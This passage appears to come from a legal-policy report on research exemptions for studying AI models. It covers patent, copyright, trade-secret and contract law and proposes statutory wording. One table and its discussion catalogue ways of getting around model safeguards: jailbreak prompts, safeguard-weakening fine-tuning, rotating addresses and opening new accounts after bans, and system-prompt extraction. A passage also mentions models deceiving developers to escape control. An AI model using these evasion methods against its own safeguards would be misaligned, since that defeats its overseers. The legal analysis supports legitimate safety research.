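Crowell & Moring's *The New EU Pharma Package* (2026), an analysis of the compromise text from April, describes the main additions. The exemption will also cover applications for pricing and reimbursement, and health technology assessments, which judge whether a treatment is worth its cost. Companies will be able to bid for public contracts before a patent expires if they wait until it has expired to sell or offer the drug. The text also protects outside suppliers and service providers. It remains unclear whether the exemption covers trials in Europe that support an application elsewhere.

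An AI law could borrow some of these details. Project B may rent computers from a cloud company, which would then hold a copy of the weights, so an exemption that protected only the researchers could leave that company liable. A laboratory in Berlin might test a model for an American agency, so the law should specify whether foreign regulators count. The new EU text also bars authorities from refusing or suspending approval of a generic drug because of the original drug's intellectual property. An AI law could likewise require regulators to consider evidence of danger even if the developer claims that the tester infringed its exclusive right.

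However, researchers should not act on such a rule before it takes effect. Crowell & Moring report that the generic drug company Zentiva cited the draft exemption in a dispute before the Unified Patent Court, but the Court of Appeal refused to consider unfinished legislation.

### Who would receive the results of AI tests

The drug exemption depends on the FDA, which reviews the data before a company may sell a drug. AI has no close equivalent. Unlike Bolar or Merck, the people who most need an exemption want to show that someone else's product is unsafe and are not seeking approval for anything. Section 271(e)(1) does not expressly require the tester to be the applicant, but it does require a law under which the information could be submitted.

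The EU's AI Act comes closest to supplying one. The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since August 2026. It may evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Developers of models that pose systemic risk must also carry out and document adversarial tests. An exemption for tests "reasonably related" to these duties would clearly cover the appointed experts and the developers' own contractors, but they need it least because they already have permission. An uninvited team could send its results to the Commission, but a court would have to decide whether an unrequested report counts as a submission under the Act.

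California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to accept reports of critical safety incidents from members of the public as well as from developers. But most kinds of incident the Act defines require actual harm. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape control, but not if the deception happens during a test designed to provoke it. Project A's findings would therefore rarely qualify, because the project works by provoking bad behavior. The United States also has no federal regulator for frontier models, though the three bills in Congress mentioned earlier would create one.

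A legislature could solve this by tying the exemption to the kind of information rather than a formal application. It could protect tests that a researcher reasonably expects to produce evidence about a risk that a named agency monitors, and let anyone submit the results. As in *Merck*, the protection should not depend on whether the researcher finds such evidence or submits it. The law should also allow publication. Otherwise, a developer could argue that a researcher who wrote a journal article had not worked "solely" for the regulator.

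Even in this form, the exemption would cover the projects unevenly. Project A would fit easily. Project D would fit if the agency monitored the security of models, and Project C would fit if it monitored dangerous traits that pass from one model to another. Whether Project B fit would depend on how specific its question was. A search for signs that a model is lying resembles the drug studies in *Merck*, but open-ended mapping of a model's activations is closer to the basic research that the justices excluded from the exemption. Yet researchers need that kind of exploration before they can design more specific tests.

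For that reason, a regulatory-testing exemption works better as an addition to the European experimental-use rule than as a replacement for it. It could fill a gap in that rule by covering some research that uses a model as a tool, such as having one developer's model write attacks on another's or grade thousands of answers. The most successful tool in *AuditBench* relied on a second model in this way. *Merck* left the status of research tools open, so an AI law should settle it expressly.

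A government that wants a particular test could also take on the liability for it, an approach that came up in *Madey*. Under a federal statute, 28 U.S.C. 1498(a), if a contractor uses a patented invention for the government with its authorization or consent, the patent owner must seek compensation from the government and can't recover damages from the contractor. The Federal Circuit rejected Madey's argument that a research grant could never bring a university under this statute, and left the question to the terms of each grant. A similar rule for model weights would let an agency commission Project D over a developer's objection and pay for any loss, but it wouldn't protect a study that no agency wanted to sponsor.

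## What copyright, anti-circumvention and trade secret law offer

Copyright, anti-circumvention and trade secret law already let people study some protected technology without a request from its owner or an agency. Many of these permissions assume that the researcher has a lawful copy of the technology or a device that runs it. They would therefore suit Project B, if it uses an openly released model, better than Projects A and D, which send queries to a developer's servers. Hosted models were also the problem in 2024, when the most direct official test of an AI research exemption so far ended in a refusal.

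### The petition and its opponents

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can temporarily exempt particular kinds of copyrighted work from Section 1201, the US ban on circumvention. The Librarian acts on the advice of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the US Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban will "more likely than not" harm lawful uses during the next three years, according to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024).

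Jonathan Weiss petitioned for permission to bypass access controls on generative AI models, solely to research their biases. HackerOne, the policy company OpenPolicy and the Hacking Policy Council, which works on legal protection for security research, supported the petition and soon widened the request to cover research into other harmful outputs, such as sexual images and copyright infringement. Some of them also wanted it to cover every kind of AI system. The Council first called this research "alignment" research, until a group of academics persuaded it to use "trustworthiness", which they considered a broader and more common term. An exemption for security research already existed, but the supporters doubted that it covered research into whether a model discriminates, because discrimination is not obviously a security flaw.

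At the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Public Hearing* (2024), Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council described a typical case. A researcher tests a system for discrimination and loses her account. She opens another with a new email address, credit card and IP address, although the terms allow only one account per person. Geiger regarded this as circumvention that needed an exemption.

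None of the large AI developers opposed the petition in its own name. The opponents were an association of app companies, the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of film, music, news and video game groups. They objected that the exemption could reach almost any product with AI in it, including disc players. They also said that the supporters had not identified a digital lock they needed to break, and that a copyright procedure was the wrong place to make AI policy. Steven Englund, who represented the coalition, added that limits on queries stop a few users from taking scarce computing capacity from others.

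Morgan Reed of the app association asked whether the researchers wanted to prevent companies from blocking an unknown hacker. Geiger replied that Section 1201 does not stop a company from suspending accounts, and that the exemption would not either.

### Why the Register refused

The Register narrowed the request to generative AI systems that companies host online, because the supporters had given no examples of obstructed research on other devices or on downloaded models. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, she accepted that the research was valuable and probably did not infringe copyright. If it did copy something protected, she thought all four fair use factors would favor the researchers. They had a different purpose from the developer, the software was functional, they needed to reproduce little of it, and their findings would not replace the product. The argument that little is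 reproduced would help Project A more than Project B, which has to copy the entire weights file.

She refused because the supporters had not shown that Section 1201 caused their difficulties. They had to prove that they could lawfully get access if the ban did not exist. Their evidence included *Masterkey*, a study of jailbreak prompts. *Masterkey* left Baidu's chatbot Ernie out of its main experiment because Baidu suspended accounts after repeated attempts, but it did not say that fear of Section 1201 stopped the researchers from getting around the suspensions. Southen had opened new Midjourney accounts, and there was no sign that the company had threatened him with a Section 1201 claim.

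Older disputes provide stronger evidence that the Digital Millennium Copyright Act can deter research. In 2001 the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues withdrew a conference paper on music watermarks after the recording industry sent them a letter warning of possible claims under the Act. They presented it later that year. The AI researchers described a general fear of liability but could not identify a particular project that the Act had stopped. Such an example is hard to provide when people may never have started the work, though the Register said that supporters did not always need to show an actual threat of litigation.

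She also thought an exemption might do harm, because people could infer that any test outside it was illegal. A new research exemption for model weights could have the same effect. A legislature could reduce the risk by stating that the exemption does not affect the legality of anything it leaves out.

Suzy Wilson, the Copyright Office's general counsel, told reporters that refusing the exemption was not a judgment on AI security research, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024). The Register suggested that Congress might wish to act. The Justice Department's computer crime section and Senator Mark Warner had both written to stress the value of such research.

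### Which test methods count as circumvention

The refusal still gave researchers some of the legal clarity they wanted. The Hacking Policy Council had repeatedly asked the Office to confirm that common test methods do not violate Section 1201, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office* welcomed the Office's reasoning despite the result. The table sets out the Register's view of each method and what else could stop a researcher who uses it.

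| Method | Circumvention under Section 1201? | Remaining obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Opening a new account after a ban | No, if the login details are valid | One-account rules; further bans |
| Hacking a login system | Possibly | Computer-misuse law |
| Slowing down after reaching a query limit | No | The limit itself |
| Rotating internet addresses to avoid a limit | Probably not | Terms of service; suspension |
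| Jailbreak prompts | Probably not | Terms on safeguards; suspension |
| Fine-tuning that weakens safeguards | Probably not | Terms of service; loss of the fine-tuning service |

Her reasoning depends on how Section 1201 defines an access control. A measure counts only if a user normally has to supply information, or apply a process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority to access a work. A password meets that definition. A query limit is different because it requires the user to send fewer queries. Even for passwords, most district courts have held that entering a valid one is not bypassing it, even if the person had no right to use it.

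Safeguards don't fit the definition either, because an almost unlimited variety of prompts will get past them. In one study that the U.S. Copyright Office cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing content even though nobody was attacking them. The system also processes a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt. The Register thought that adding seemingly random text to the end of a prompt to make the model answer came closest to traditional circumvention, but she doubted that even this qualified.

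Her view gives researchers a good argument, but courts can read the statute differently, and she described parts of the record as thin. NTIA, which the Office has to consult, agreed with her about accounts and query limits but not about all jailbreaks. NTIA would treat it as circumvention if a researcher tricked a model into revealing its system prompt, the hidden instructions that a developer adds to each conversation. Project A could avoid the problem by testing only how the model behaves. Project D might want the system prompt as evidence of what leaks through the interface, and it would face more legal risk because a person may have written the prompt, so copyright could protect it.

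The decision also leaves open what happens when a developer puts an encrypted model on a phone. If Project B's team bought the phone and decrypted the model, it would be doing what Section 1201 expressly calls circumvention. The team could argue that the weights aren't copyrighted, but the encryption might also protect ordinary software that is copyrighted. This is one of the few situations where an anti-circumvention exemption could make a real difference to AI research.

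NTIA supported an exemption that would cover hosted systems even when the operator objected. The Register had "significant reservations" about this. Earlier exemptions covered works and devices that people had lawfully acquired, whereas this one would apply to other people's servers. She also mentioned the risk of abuse and the cost of the computing, which could make it harder for companies to offer free or cheap services. For Project A, that cost should be small, because 20,000 queries are few for a large service and the team can pay for them. Cost is a stronger objection to an attack like the one by Carlini's team, which could take far more queries.

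### The 2027 cycle

The next round has begun. On October 28, 2026, the U.S. Copyright Office published a proposed rule that groups the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, according to its *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026). Supporters must submit their evidence by December 7, 2026, and opponents by February 22, 2027. Replies are due on March 22.

The Office's overview names only Class 8, on software repair, so it does not show whether any of the ten classes covers AI research. The petition period closed on August 24, 2026. If nobody requested an AI research exemption by then, the next opportunity under the usual timetable would be the cycle that ends in 2030. A group that did request one would need stronger evidence than was offered in 2024, such as a named project that stopped because of Section 1201, or an encrypted model that researchers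 could study if the ban did not apply.

The existing exemption for security research looks likely to continue. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* lists it, and the Register intends to renew every current exemption except the one for repairing medical devices. Renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030.

### Encryption research and security testing

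Section 1201 also contains permanent exemptions. Subsection (g) lets researchers break encryption to find flaws in encryption technology. They must have lawfully obtained the encrypted copy of a published work, and they must first try in good faith to get permission. Breaking the encryption must be necessary for the research, and must not infringe copyright or violate another law, such as the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Courts also consider whether the researchers have suitable training or experience, whether they told the copyright owner what they found, and whether they published their findings in a way that advances knowledge or in a way that helps infringers.

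The duty to ask for permission is useful because researchers can go ahead even if the owner refuses. Under a rule like subsection (g), Carlini's team could have asked developers other than OpenAI and continued without their approval. But neither Project D nor Project A has a copy of the model, so both would fail the first condition unless a new law replaced "copy" with "lawful access". Project B would meet it with a downloaded model. The new law would also have to cover research on subjects other than encryption, since none of these projects studies encryption. That limit might have excluded Felten's team, which studied watermarks, because a watermark marks a recording without scrambling it.

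Subsection (j) covers good-faith testing for security flaws, but only if the computer's owner or operator authorizes it. It is nearly useless to Projects A and D without the developer's permission, because the developer operates the servers. Project B's team can authorize tests on its own computers, but it would still have to be looking for a security flaw, which would exclude most work on how a model represents a user's politics. Courts consider whether the tester used the findings solely to improve the operator's security or shared them with the developer, so an academic who published first would have a weaker case.

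The temporary exemption for security research is somewhat broader, because researchers may work on any lawfully acquired device without the manufacturer's consent. They still need the operator's permission to test someone else's system. The work must be done in an environment designed to avoid harm, and its results must be used mainly to improve security or safety. NTIA asked the Register to interpret "security flaw or vulnerability" as including some biased or infringing outputs. She declined, partly because nobody had petitioned for that change. A new law could avoid this dispute over scope by listing dangerous and discriminatory behavior alongside security flaws.

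The permanent permissions have an advantage over the temporary exemptions because they also cover tools. The Librarian can exempt a person who circumvents an access control but cannot allow anyone to supply the tools for doing so, as the Federal Register's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2021) explains. Subsection (g) lets researchers build tools and give them to collaborators, and subsection (j) lets people distribute tools made solely for security testing. Any AI law that restricted tools would need similar wording, because few teams write all their own testing software.

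Another temporary exemption lets researchers at nonprofit universities break the digital locks on films and electronic books to analyze large collections of them by computer. In 2024 the Register recommended allowing researchers from other nonprofit universities to use such a collection through a secure connection, with checks on who is logging in. The exemption for books excludes computer programs, so it would not cover weights if they counted as programs. But Project B's team could give another laboratory similar access to its weights, so that the laboratory could repeat the experiments on the same servers without creating another copy that could be stolen.

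### The European right to study a program

Article 5(3) of the EU's Software Directive entitles anyone with a right to use a copy of a program to "observe, study or test the functioning of the program". The purpose must be to find the ideas and principles behind any element of the program. The user can do this only while loading, displaying, running, transmitting or storing the program as she is already entitled to. She does not have to be an academic, ask permission or report her findings.

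Competitors can use the right too. In *SAS Institute v. World Programming* (2012), a company had bought licensed copies of SAS's statistics software, studied how they worked and written a competing program that behaved in the same way. The EU's Court of Justice held that a licensee may study a program within these limits, and that copyright does not protect the program's functionality.

If the law treated weights as a program, which is uncertain, Project B would fit well, because the team reads activations while running the model, which its license already allows. Fine-tuning would probably not fit, because changing a program is not one of the listed acts. A separate rule on decompilation covers taking a program apart so that other software can work with it, as Section 1201(f) does in the United States.

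The verbs fit Project A almost perfectly, but the condition about a copy causes the same problem as in subsection (g), because the team sends text to a program that stays on someone else's computer. A court might decide that a paying customer has a right to use that copy, or that she has bought only a service. Finding that a model gives dangerous advice may also reveal a behavior without revealing any idea or principle behind it. For Project D, the method for finding a model's width might count as studying its design, while recovering a whole layer looks more like copying the program. An AI version should therefore name behavior and technical characteristics as subjects of study and specify how much of the model a team may reconstruct.

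### The chip-design precedent

The American law on chip designs is the closest precedent for a new right in model weights. In 1984 Congress decided that existing law did not adequately protect the layout patterns of semiconductor chips, which were expensive to design and cheap to copy. It created a separate ten-year right, and the original law permitted reverse engineering.

That permission, 17 U.S.C. 906, lets anyone reproduce a protected layout solely to teach, analyze or evaluate the techniques or circuitry in it. They may then use what they learned in an original layout of their own, including one they sell. The law does not require them to be academics, notify the owner or obtain the chip lawfully. If the new right had a similarly worded permission, Project B could copy and analyze an open model with few legal doubts, and Project D could keep a recovered layer for analysis. Project A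 copies no weights, so it would need the permission only if the new right also restricted queries or outputs. In that case, a clause that allowed only reproduction would not protect it.

The freedom to build an original competitor is harder to apply to model weights. Chip engineers could point to their own design work as evidence of originality, but a company that trained a model on a rival's outputs could also claim that its weights were original, since training would have produced different numbers. A legislature could let people analyze a model without also letting them build a competitor.

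The chip law has rarely been litigated, but *Brooktree v. Advanced Micro Devices* (1992) shows that records of independent work do not settle a case. AMD said it had reverse engineered Brooktree's chip and produced a paper trail to prove it, but the jury found against AMD and the Federal Circuit upheld the verdict. Direct copying of weights should be easier to prove, because two models trained independently will almost never have the same weights.

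### Reverse engineering a trade secret

The Defend Trade Secrets Act, the federal law that lets owners sue over stolen secrets, excludes reverse engineering and independent discovery from its definition of improper means. The exclusion does not require an academic purpose or a good motive. But misrepresentation is an improper means, so a team that registers under a false name may lose the exclusion.

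Project A should face little risk under the Act if it obtained its account honestly, because most answers to safety questions are not the developer's secrets. Project B does not need the exclusion if it uses a published model. Project D, which works backward from a public interface to a hidden parameter, has the most at stake. Its method is close to the ordinary meaning of reverse engineering, but courts have not yet ruled on it. A legislature could settle the question by defining reverse engineering to include queries through a validly obtained account.

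The Act also protects people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if their only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who worked inside a company might rely on this protection. It would not cover a journal article, or a report about a danger that no law forbids.

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive describes the permitted acts in more detail. A person may lawfully acquire a secret by observing, studying, disassembling or testing a product that is available to the public, or one lawfully in their possession if they have no valid legal duty to limit their acquisition of the secret. A hosted model that anyone can sign up for is arguably available to the public, so Projects A and D might qualify even though neither has a copy. That gives the Trade Secrets Directive an advantage over the Software Directive, although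 lawyers could dispute whether a service is a "product" and whether the condition about legal duties also applies to public products. How far a developer can restrict these acts by contract is a separate question.

The Directive also protects a person who reveals misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity to protect the general public interest. This could cover a researcher who proves that a developer lied about its safety tests, but it might not cover one who proves that a carefully tested model sometimes fails, since nobody may have done anything wrong. Another provision makes it lawful to acquire, use or disclose a trade secret to the extent that EU or national law allows it. A European research exemption for weights could therefore also protect researchers from trade secret claims, particularly if it expressly permitted publication.

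### The three projects under each model

The next table assumes that a legislature rewrote each permission to cover AI models instead, but kept its conditions. Projects A and D use a hosted model without the developer's approval, and Project B uses an openly released one.

| Model for the exemption | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption research, Section 1201(g) | No, because the team has no copy | Yes, after asking permission | No, because the team has no copy |
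| Security testing, Section 1201(j), and the temporary exemption | No | Only if it looks for security flaws | No |
| Software Directive, Article 5(3) | Uncertain without a copy | Yes, except for modifying weights | Uncertain without a copy |
| Chip-design law, 17 U.S.C. 906 | Not if the right restricts queries | Yes | Yes for copying and analysis, but not for queries |
| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Yes, with an honest account | Unnecessary for public weights | Probably, but untested |
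| EU Trade Secrets Directive | Probably | Unnecessary for public weights | Probably, but disputable |

A drafter could combine the chip law's permission to copy for analysis with the verbs in Article 5(3), and extend both to anyone with lawful access to a model. That would cover all three projects at the start. A researcher who loses her account and opens another is a more difficult case. The Register's decision suggests that she has not circumvented a lock, but her access may still be unlawful. If a ban always made access unlawful, a developer could end the exemption for any researcher by closing her account. But a law that ignored bans entirely would let a commercial copier keep returning under new names. The law could instead disregard a ban that the developer imposed because of the protected research, while letting it enforce bans for fraud, unpaid bills or harm to other users.

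## Keeping license terms from cancelling an exemption

A research exemption is of little use to researchers if the terms of service they accepted forbid the exempted act, because the developer can still sue them for breach of contract. Lawyers call this contractual override. The EU, the United Kingdom and Singapore void some terms that override exemptions, while American courts disagree about whether such terms are valid. An exemption for AI research therefore needs its own rule against override, which also has to deal with account closures.

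### Clauses that would block the four projects

Bans on training with a model's outputs vary in strictness. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* forbid training competing models, and Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* have a similar rule. SpaceXSI, the successor to xAI and the maker of Grok, is stricter. Its *Terms of Service - Enterprise* (October 2026) bar business customers from training any AI system on outputs unless their order form allows it. Project C would break that rule even if its small model never left the laboratory.

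The May 2025 version of OpenAI's business agreement bans only competing models and adds a "Permitted Exception". Customers may fine-tune models through OpenAI's service, and may train models that mainly classify or organize data if they don't distribute or sell those models. Project C could therefore train its student model through OpenAI. If the drafters of H.R. 8283 borrowed the undefined phrase "permitted exception" from contracts like this one, the bill probably excludes only training that the owner chooses to permit.

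OpenAI's agreement also defines reverse engineering to include "model extraction or stealing attacks", which describes Project D. The ban on reverse engineering does not apply where it is contrary to applicable law, and Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) contain a similar exception. A statute that voided such bans would trigger both exceptions without either company changing its terms, but one that only permitted the research might not, because the exceptions depend on whether the law forbids the ban.

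Rules on automated querying often depend on the type of account. Anthropic's consumer terms prohibit access by bot or script except for API customers, so Project A could avoid the ban by using an API account. Luma AI, a video-generation company, offers no such option in its general *Terms of Service* (2026), which forbid access through any software tool or agent and also forbid any security test.

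Luma also forbids customers to "publish benchmarks or performance information about the Services". Cognition's *Enterprise Terms of Service*, which cover AI coding tools, have a similar clause. In May 2026 xAI's business terms prohibited tools that "benchmark any Services". The October version dropped those words but treats "performance information relating to the Services" as the company's confidential information. Customers own their outputs under the same terms, so Project A's team could own all 20,000 answers and still break the contract by publishing the percentage that were dangerous. The duty of confidence lasts for five years after the contract ends, and the usual cap on damages doesn't apply to breaches of it.

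Restrictions on publishing can also apply to early access or come from someone other than the developer. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* forbid customers from showing outputs to third parties, though Google exempts a list of models. MLCommons, which owns the AILuminate safety benchmark, restricts publication of unofficial results from it. A rule that voided only developers' terms would leave MLCommons's restriction in place.

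Licenses for downloadable models can contain similar clauses. Meta's license for Llama 2 prohibited using the model or its outputs to improve any other large language model. The license for Llama 3.3 has no such ban, but anyone who distributes a model trained on its outputs must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name.

### Laws that void contrary terms

EU software law has barred contracts from overriding certain exemptions since 1991. Article 8 of the current Software Directive voids contract terms that contradict the right to study a program, make a backup copy, or decompile the program so that other software can work with it.

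This rule was at issue in *SAS Institute v. World Programming*. World Programming had used SAS's learning edition to develop its competing program, although the license allowed only non-production use. According to 8 New Square's *SAS Institute Inc v World Programming Limited*, the English High Court took the view in 2010 that this use was outside the license but within the right to study a program, so the terms that prevented it were void. On that view, World Programming had neither broken the contract nor infringed copyright by using the learning edition. The judge asked the EU's Court of Justice to confirm his interpretation, and it broadly did so in *SAS Institute v WPL* (2012).

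SAS won in the United States, where a federal court in North Carolina held that World Programming had broken the license's ban on reverse engineering, and a jury also found fraud. The court tripled the jury's award to about $79 million, and an appeals court upheld the result in 2017. The next year the English High Court refused to enforce the American judgment, partly because doing so would have undermined the Software Directive.

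Three other laws apply the same idea to research that uses computers to analyze large collections of material.

| Law | What it protects | Who can use it | Effect on contrary terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Software Directive, Article 8 | Studying a program, backup copies, decompiling for interoperability | People with a right to use the program | Void |
| EU copyright directive of 2019, Article 7 | Text and data mining for scientific research, among other uses | For mining, research organizations and cultural heritage institutions | Unenforceable |
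| UK Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 | Studying a program; computational analysis for noncommercial research | Lawful users of a program; anyone with lawful access to the material | Void for studying a program; unenforceable for analysis |
| Singapore Copyright Act 2021 | Computational data analysis | Anyone with lawful access, including companies | Void |

The 2019 directive also has a broader mining exception that companies can use, but Article 7 doesn't protect it, and copyright owners can opt out. If an AI exemption had the same weakness, developers could cancel it by adding an opt-out to their terms.

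If an exemption depends on lawful access, a developer could argue that a researcher loses that access when she breaks its terms, even if the law has voided them. Singapore's law addresses this problem. Under an illustration in the Act, access that breaches a database's terms of use is unlawful, unless the Act voids the terms breached. Singapore's rule also applies despite a clause that selects foreign law mainly to avoid it. This matters for AI because developers choose the law that governs their contracts. SpaceXSI applies Texas law to all its business customers, and OpenAI's agreement applies Irish law to customers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK.

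### When there is no right to limit

These rules protect exceptions to copyright and related rights, so they may have no effect if no such right exists. PR Aviation, which ran a flight-comparison website, faced this problem after it collected Ryanair's flight data. According to Gowling WLG, Ryanair's terms prohibited commercial use and screen scraping (automatically collecting data from a website) without a license. Ryanair sued in the Netherlands for breach of contract and for infringement of its copyright and database right.

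PR Aviation relied on the EU's Database Directive. As the Law Gazette explains, Articles 6 and 8 allow lawful users to make normal use of a database, and Article 15 prevents the owner from removing that freedom by contract. But in *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), the EU's Court of Justice was asked about a database that neither copyright nor the database right protected. The Court held that the Directive, including its mandatory exceptions, doesn't apply to such a database, so the owner may restrict its use by contract, subject to national law.

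The result is odd because an owner with no exclusive right can forbid things that an owner with one must allow. PR Aviation objected that this would make the database right less attractive to owners. In Principle's *Using someone else's database* reports the Court's answer that protection depends on the objective features of the database. An owner whose database qualifies can't avoid the exceptions by giving up the right.

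Model weights could fall into the same gap. If EU law doesn't treat them as a program or a protected database, researchers can't rely on Article 8 or Article 15 and are bound by whatever limits the developer's contract sets.

### Whether a new right would help researchers

*Ryanair* suggests that researchers might be better off if developers had a right in their weights, as long as contracts couldn't remove the exceptions to that right. This could be true for Projects A and D. Both teams have accepted terms that restrict their work, and a new right would come with a rule that voided those terms.

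But such a right would also bind people who never accepted any terms. The next table compares contract alone with two possible reforms: a new right with exceptions that contracts can't remove, and a rule that creates no new right but voids contract terms that would block the same uses.

| Situation | Contract alone | New right with protected exceptions | Override rule without a new right |
|---|---|---|---|
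| Project A or D, within the exemption | The terms apply | The terms are void | The terms are void |
| Project B gets an open model without accepting a license | No contract applies | Lawful only within the exemption | No contract applies |
| A company trains on outputs that Project C published | No contract applies | Possible infringement | No contract applies |
| A customer's research falls outside the exemption | Possible breach of contract | Possible breach and infringement | Possible breach of contract |

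The second reform is at least as good for researchers in every row. *Ryanair* doesn't rule it out, since the Court expressly left national law free to limit such contracts. The United States already has a similar rule for reviews. The Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids terms in standard contracts that stop individuals from publishing reviews or performance assessments, whether or not the seller owns any intellectual property. Researchers would therefore benefit from a new right only if a legislature refused to void these terms without creating that right. Even then, they would have to weigh the gain for hosted models against the new restrictions on open ones.

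### Disagreement among American courts

American law has no general rule that stops license terms from overriding an exemption. Researchers usually have to argue preemption, meaning that federal copyright law displaces a claim under state contract law.

In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), the Seventh Circuit enforced a license on telephone listings that it assumed were not copyrightable, even though that assumption favored the researcher's side of this argument. ProCD had spent more than $10 million combining over 3,000 telephone directories into a database. Matthew Zeidenberg bought the consumer edition, which its license limited to noncommercial use, and offered the listings online. The court reasoned that a contract affects only its parties, so it doesn't create a right equivalent to copyright.

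The Federal Circuit went further in *Bowers v. Baystate* (2003). Harold Bowers sold design software under a license that banned reverse engineering, and a jury awarded him $3.8 million because Baystate had breached it. The majority accepted that copyright law might allow reverse engineering as fair use, but held that customers can give up this freedom by accepting a standard license. Judge Timothy Dyk, dissenting, would have enforced a ban that the parties had negotiated, but not one that the seller imposed on every buyer.

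Two later decisions reached the opposite result. The website Genius, which did not own the copyright in the song lyrics it transcribed, accused Google of breaching its terms by copying the transcriptions. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that federal law preempted the claim because it was in substance a copyright claim. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2023.

The judge in *X Corp. v. Bright Data* (2024) used a different theory, that copyright law preempts a claim if enforcing it would undermine copyright law's purpose. JD Supra distinguishes this from express preemption, which applies when the claim is equivalent to copyright. According to *X Corp. v. Bright Data is the Decision We've Been Waiting For* (2024), he saw two conflicts. X was controlling posts whose copyright belonged to its users, and it banned scraping even when the copying would be fair use. The blog Property,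 intangible (2024) describes his reasoning as going much further than the usual test of equivalence, and quotes his objection to "a massive regime of adhesive terms" that would change the rights of the public at large.

That reasoning could apply to terms on AI outputs. Like X, a developer usually has no copyright in the material it restricts, and OpenAI's terms assign the outputs to the customer. A ban on using outputs for training resembles the restrictions in *Genius* and *Bright Data* because it controls copying. A ban on publishing benchmarks is harder to challenge this way, since measuring a model's performance doesn't have to involve copying anything that copyright covers. *Bright Data* is also only one trial judge's decision, and X returned to court with repaired and new claims (*X Corp. v. Bright Data Ltd*, Northern District of California, 2024).

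The best-known American case on benchmark bans was about deception. Network Associates, which made McAfee antivirus software, prohibited customers from publishing reviews or test results without its permission. CRN's *Judge Orders Network Associates To Drop Speech Ban* reports that New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, sued, and that a state judge ordered the company to stop using the clause in January 2003. Bowman (2003), in *Court: Network Associates can't gag users*, reports that the judge called the ban deceptive because it implied that reviewers would be breaking the law.

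This victory may be of limited use to researchers. Law Journal Newsletters' *e-Commerce Docket Sheet* (2003) notes that the ban was unenforceable because it was in a notice separate from the license agreement. Luma and Cognition put their bans in the agreement itself. The Consumer Review Fairness Act offers some protection against such bans, but it protects individuals, so it might not help a university that holds the account. It also lets companies prohibit disclosure of trade secrets and confidential commercial information, and SpaceXSI could argue that its clause on performance information does only that.

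None of these cases would settle how contracts interact with a new right in model weights. The Copyright Act's main preemption rule concerns rights equivalent to copyright, so if Congress created a separate right without mentioning contracts, courts would have to decide the question case by case.

### The case for freedom of contract

Contracts let a seller charge different prices for different uses. ProCD sold its database cheaply to consumers and charged businesses more, and the Seventh Circuit thought consumers might have paid more if the company couldn't enforce separate prices. AI developers might likewise stop offering cheap or free accounts if they couldn't limit how customers used them.

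Researchers can also benefit from accepting restrictions. An evaluator may agree to keep some results secret in return for seeing a model before release or working on the company's servers. If the law made all such promises unenforceable, developers would probably invite fewer evaluators. A developer may also have good reasons to object to a benchmark, for example if a competitor ran it badly or used a preview model that would never be sold.

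These arguments are stronger for negotiated agreements than for standard terms, which users rarely read and can't change. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (2026) cites earlier work that found terms of service too complex for users to understand or fully consent to. Competition between developers doesn't help much either, because a researcher who wants to know whether Luma's model is safe can't switch to another video generator the way a dissatisfied customer can. Judge Dyk's distinction is therefore a sensible basis for a rule. The law could void restrictions in standard terms but enforce a confidentiality agreement that gives an evaluator access the public doesn't have.

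Bad benchmarks are a separate problem, and banning all benchmarks is too broad a solution. A legislature could instead require researchers to publish the model version, settings and test method, so that the developer can show any errors in the benchmark.

### What voiding a term leaves undone

If a term is void, the developer can't sue for its breach, but the customer doesn't gain a right to continued service. How much this matters depends on the rest of the contract. OpenAI's business agreement lets it suspend service for a violation, a legal requirement or a security emergency. Breaking a void term shouldn't count as a violation, so the rule against override would give Project A some protection. But the agreement defines an emergency to include any use that could reasonably create a "credible risk of harm" or liability, which gives OpenAI considerable discretion.

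Other contracts give the developer much more freedom. Anthropic's consumer terms let the company suspend access at any time without notice. SpaceXSI can end a business contract for any reason with 30 days' notice, though it must refund prepaid fees for the unused period. Under either contract, a developer could stop a research project without mentioning the research.

A rule against override could address this with wording such as the following:

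1. A term has no effect to the extent that it prevents or restricts an act this exemption permits, or penalizes a person for doing the act or publishing its results.
2. "Term" includes a license condition, usage policy, notice or confidentiality clause, whichever country's law governs it.
3. This section applies whether or not an exclusive right protects the model.
4. Breaking a term that has no effect does not make a person's access unlawful.
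5. A provider must not close, suspend, slow or degrade an account, or refuse to restore it, because of a permitted act. If the provider does so within 90 days after the account holder notifies it of the research, it must state its reason in writing and prove that the research was not the reason.
6. A court may order the provider to restore the account, and no term may limit this remedy.
7. This section does not affect a confidentiality agreement that the parties negotiated individually in return for access unavailable to the public, or a term that another law requires.

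Paragraph 3 closes the gap that *Ryanair* exposed. Paragraph 6 is needed because ordinary remedies are of almost no use to a researcher. Anthropic's consumer terms limit its liability to six months of fees or $100, whichever is greater. OpenAI's consumer terms send most disputes to private arbitration, although either side may ask a court to stop unauthorized use. The last exception in paragraph 7 prevents a conflict with laws that require certain terms. Henderson and Lemley give the California AI Transparency Act as an example.

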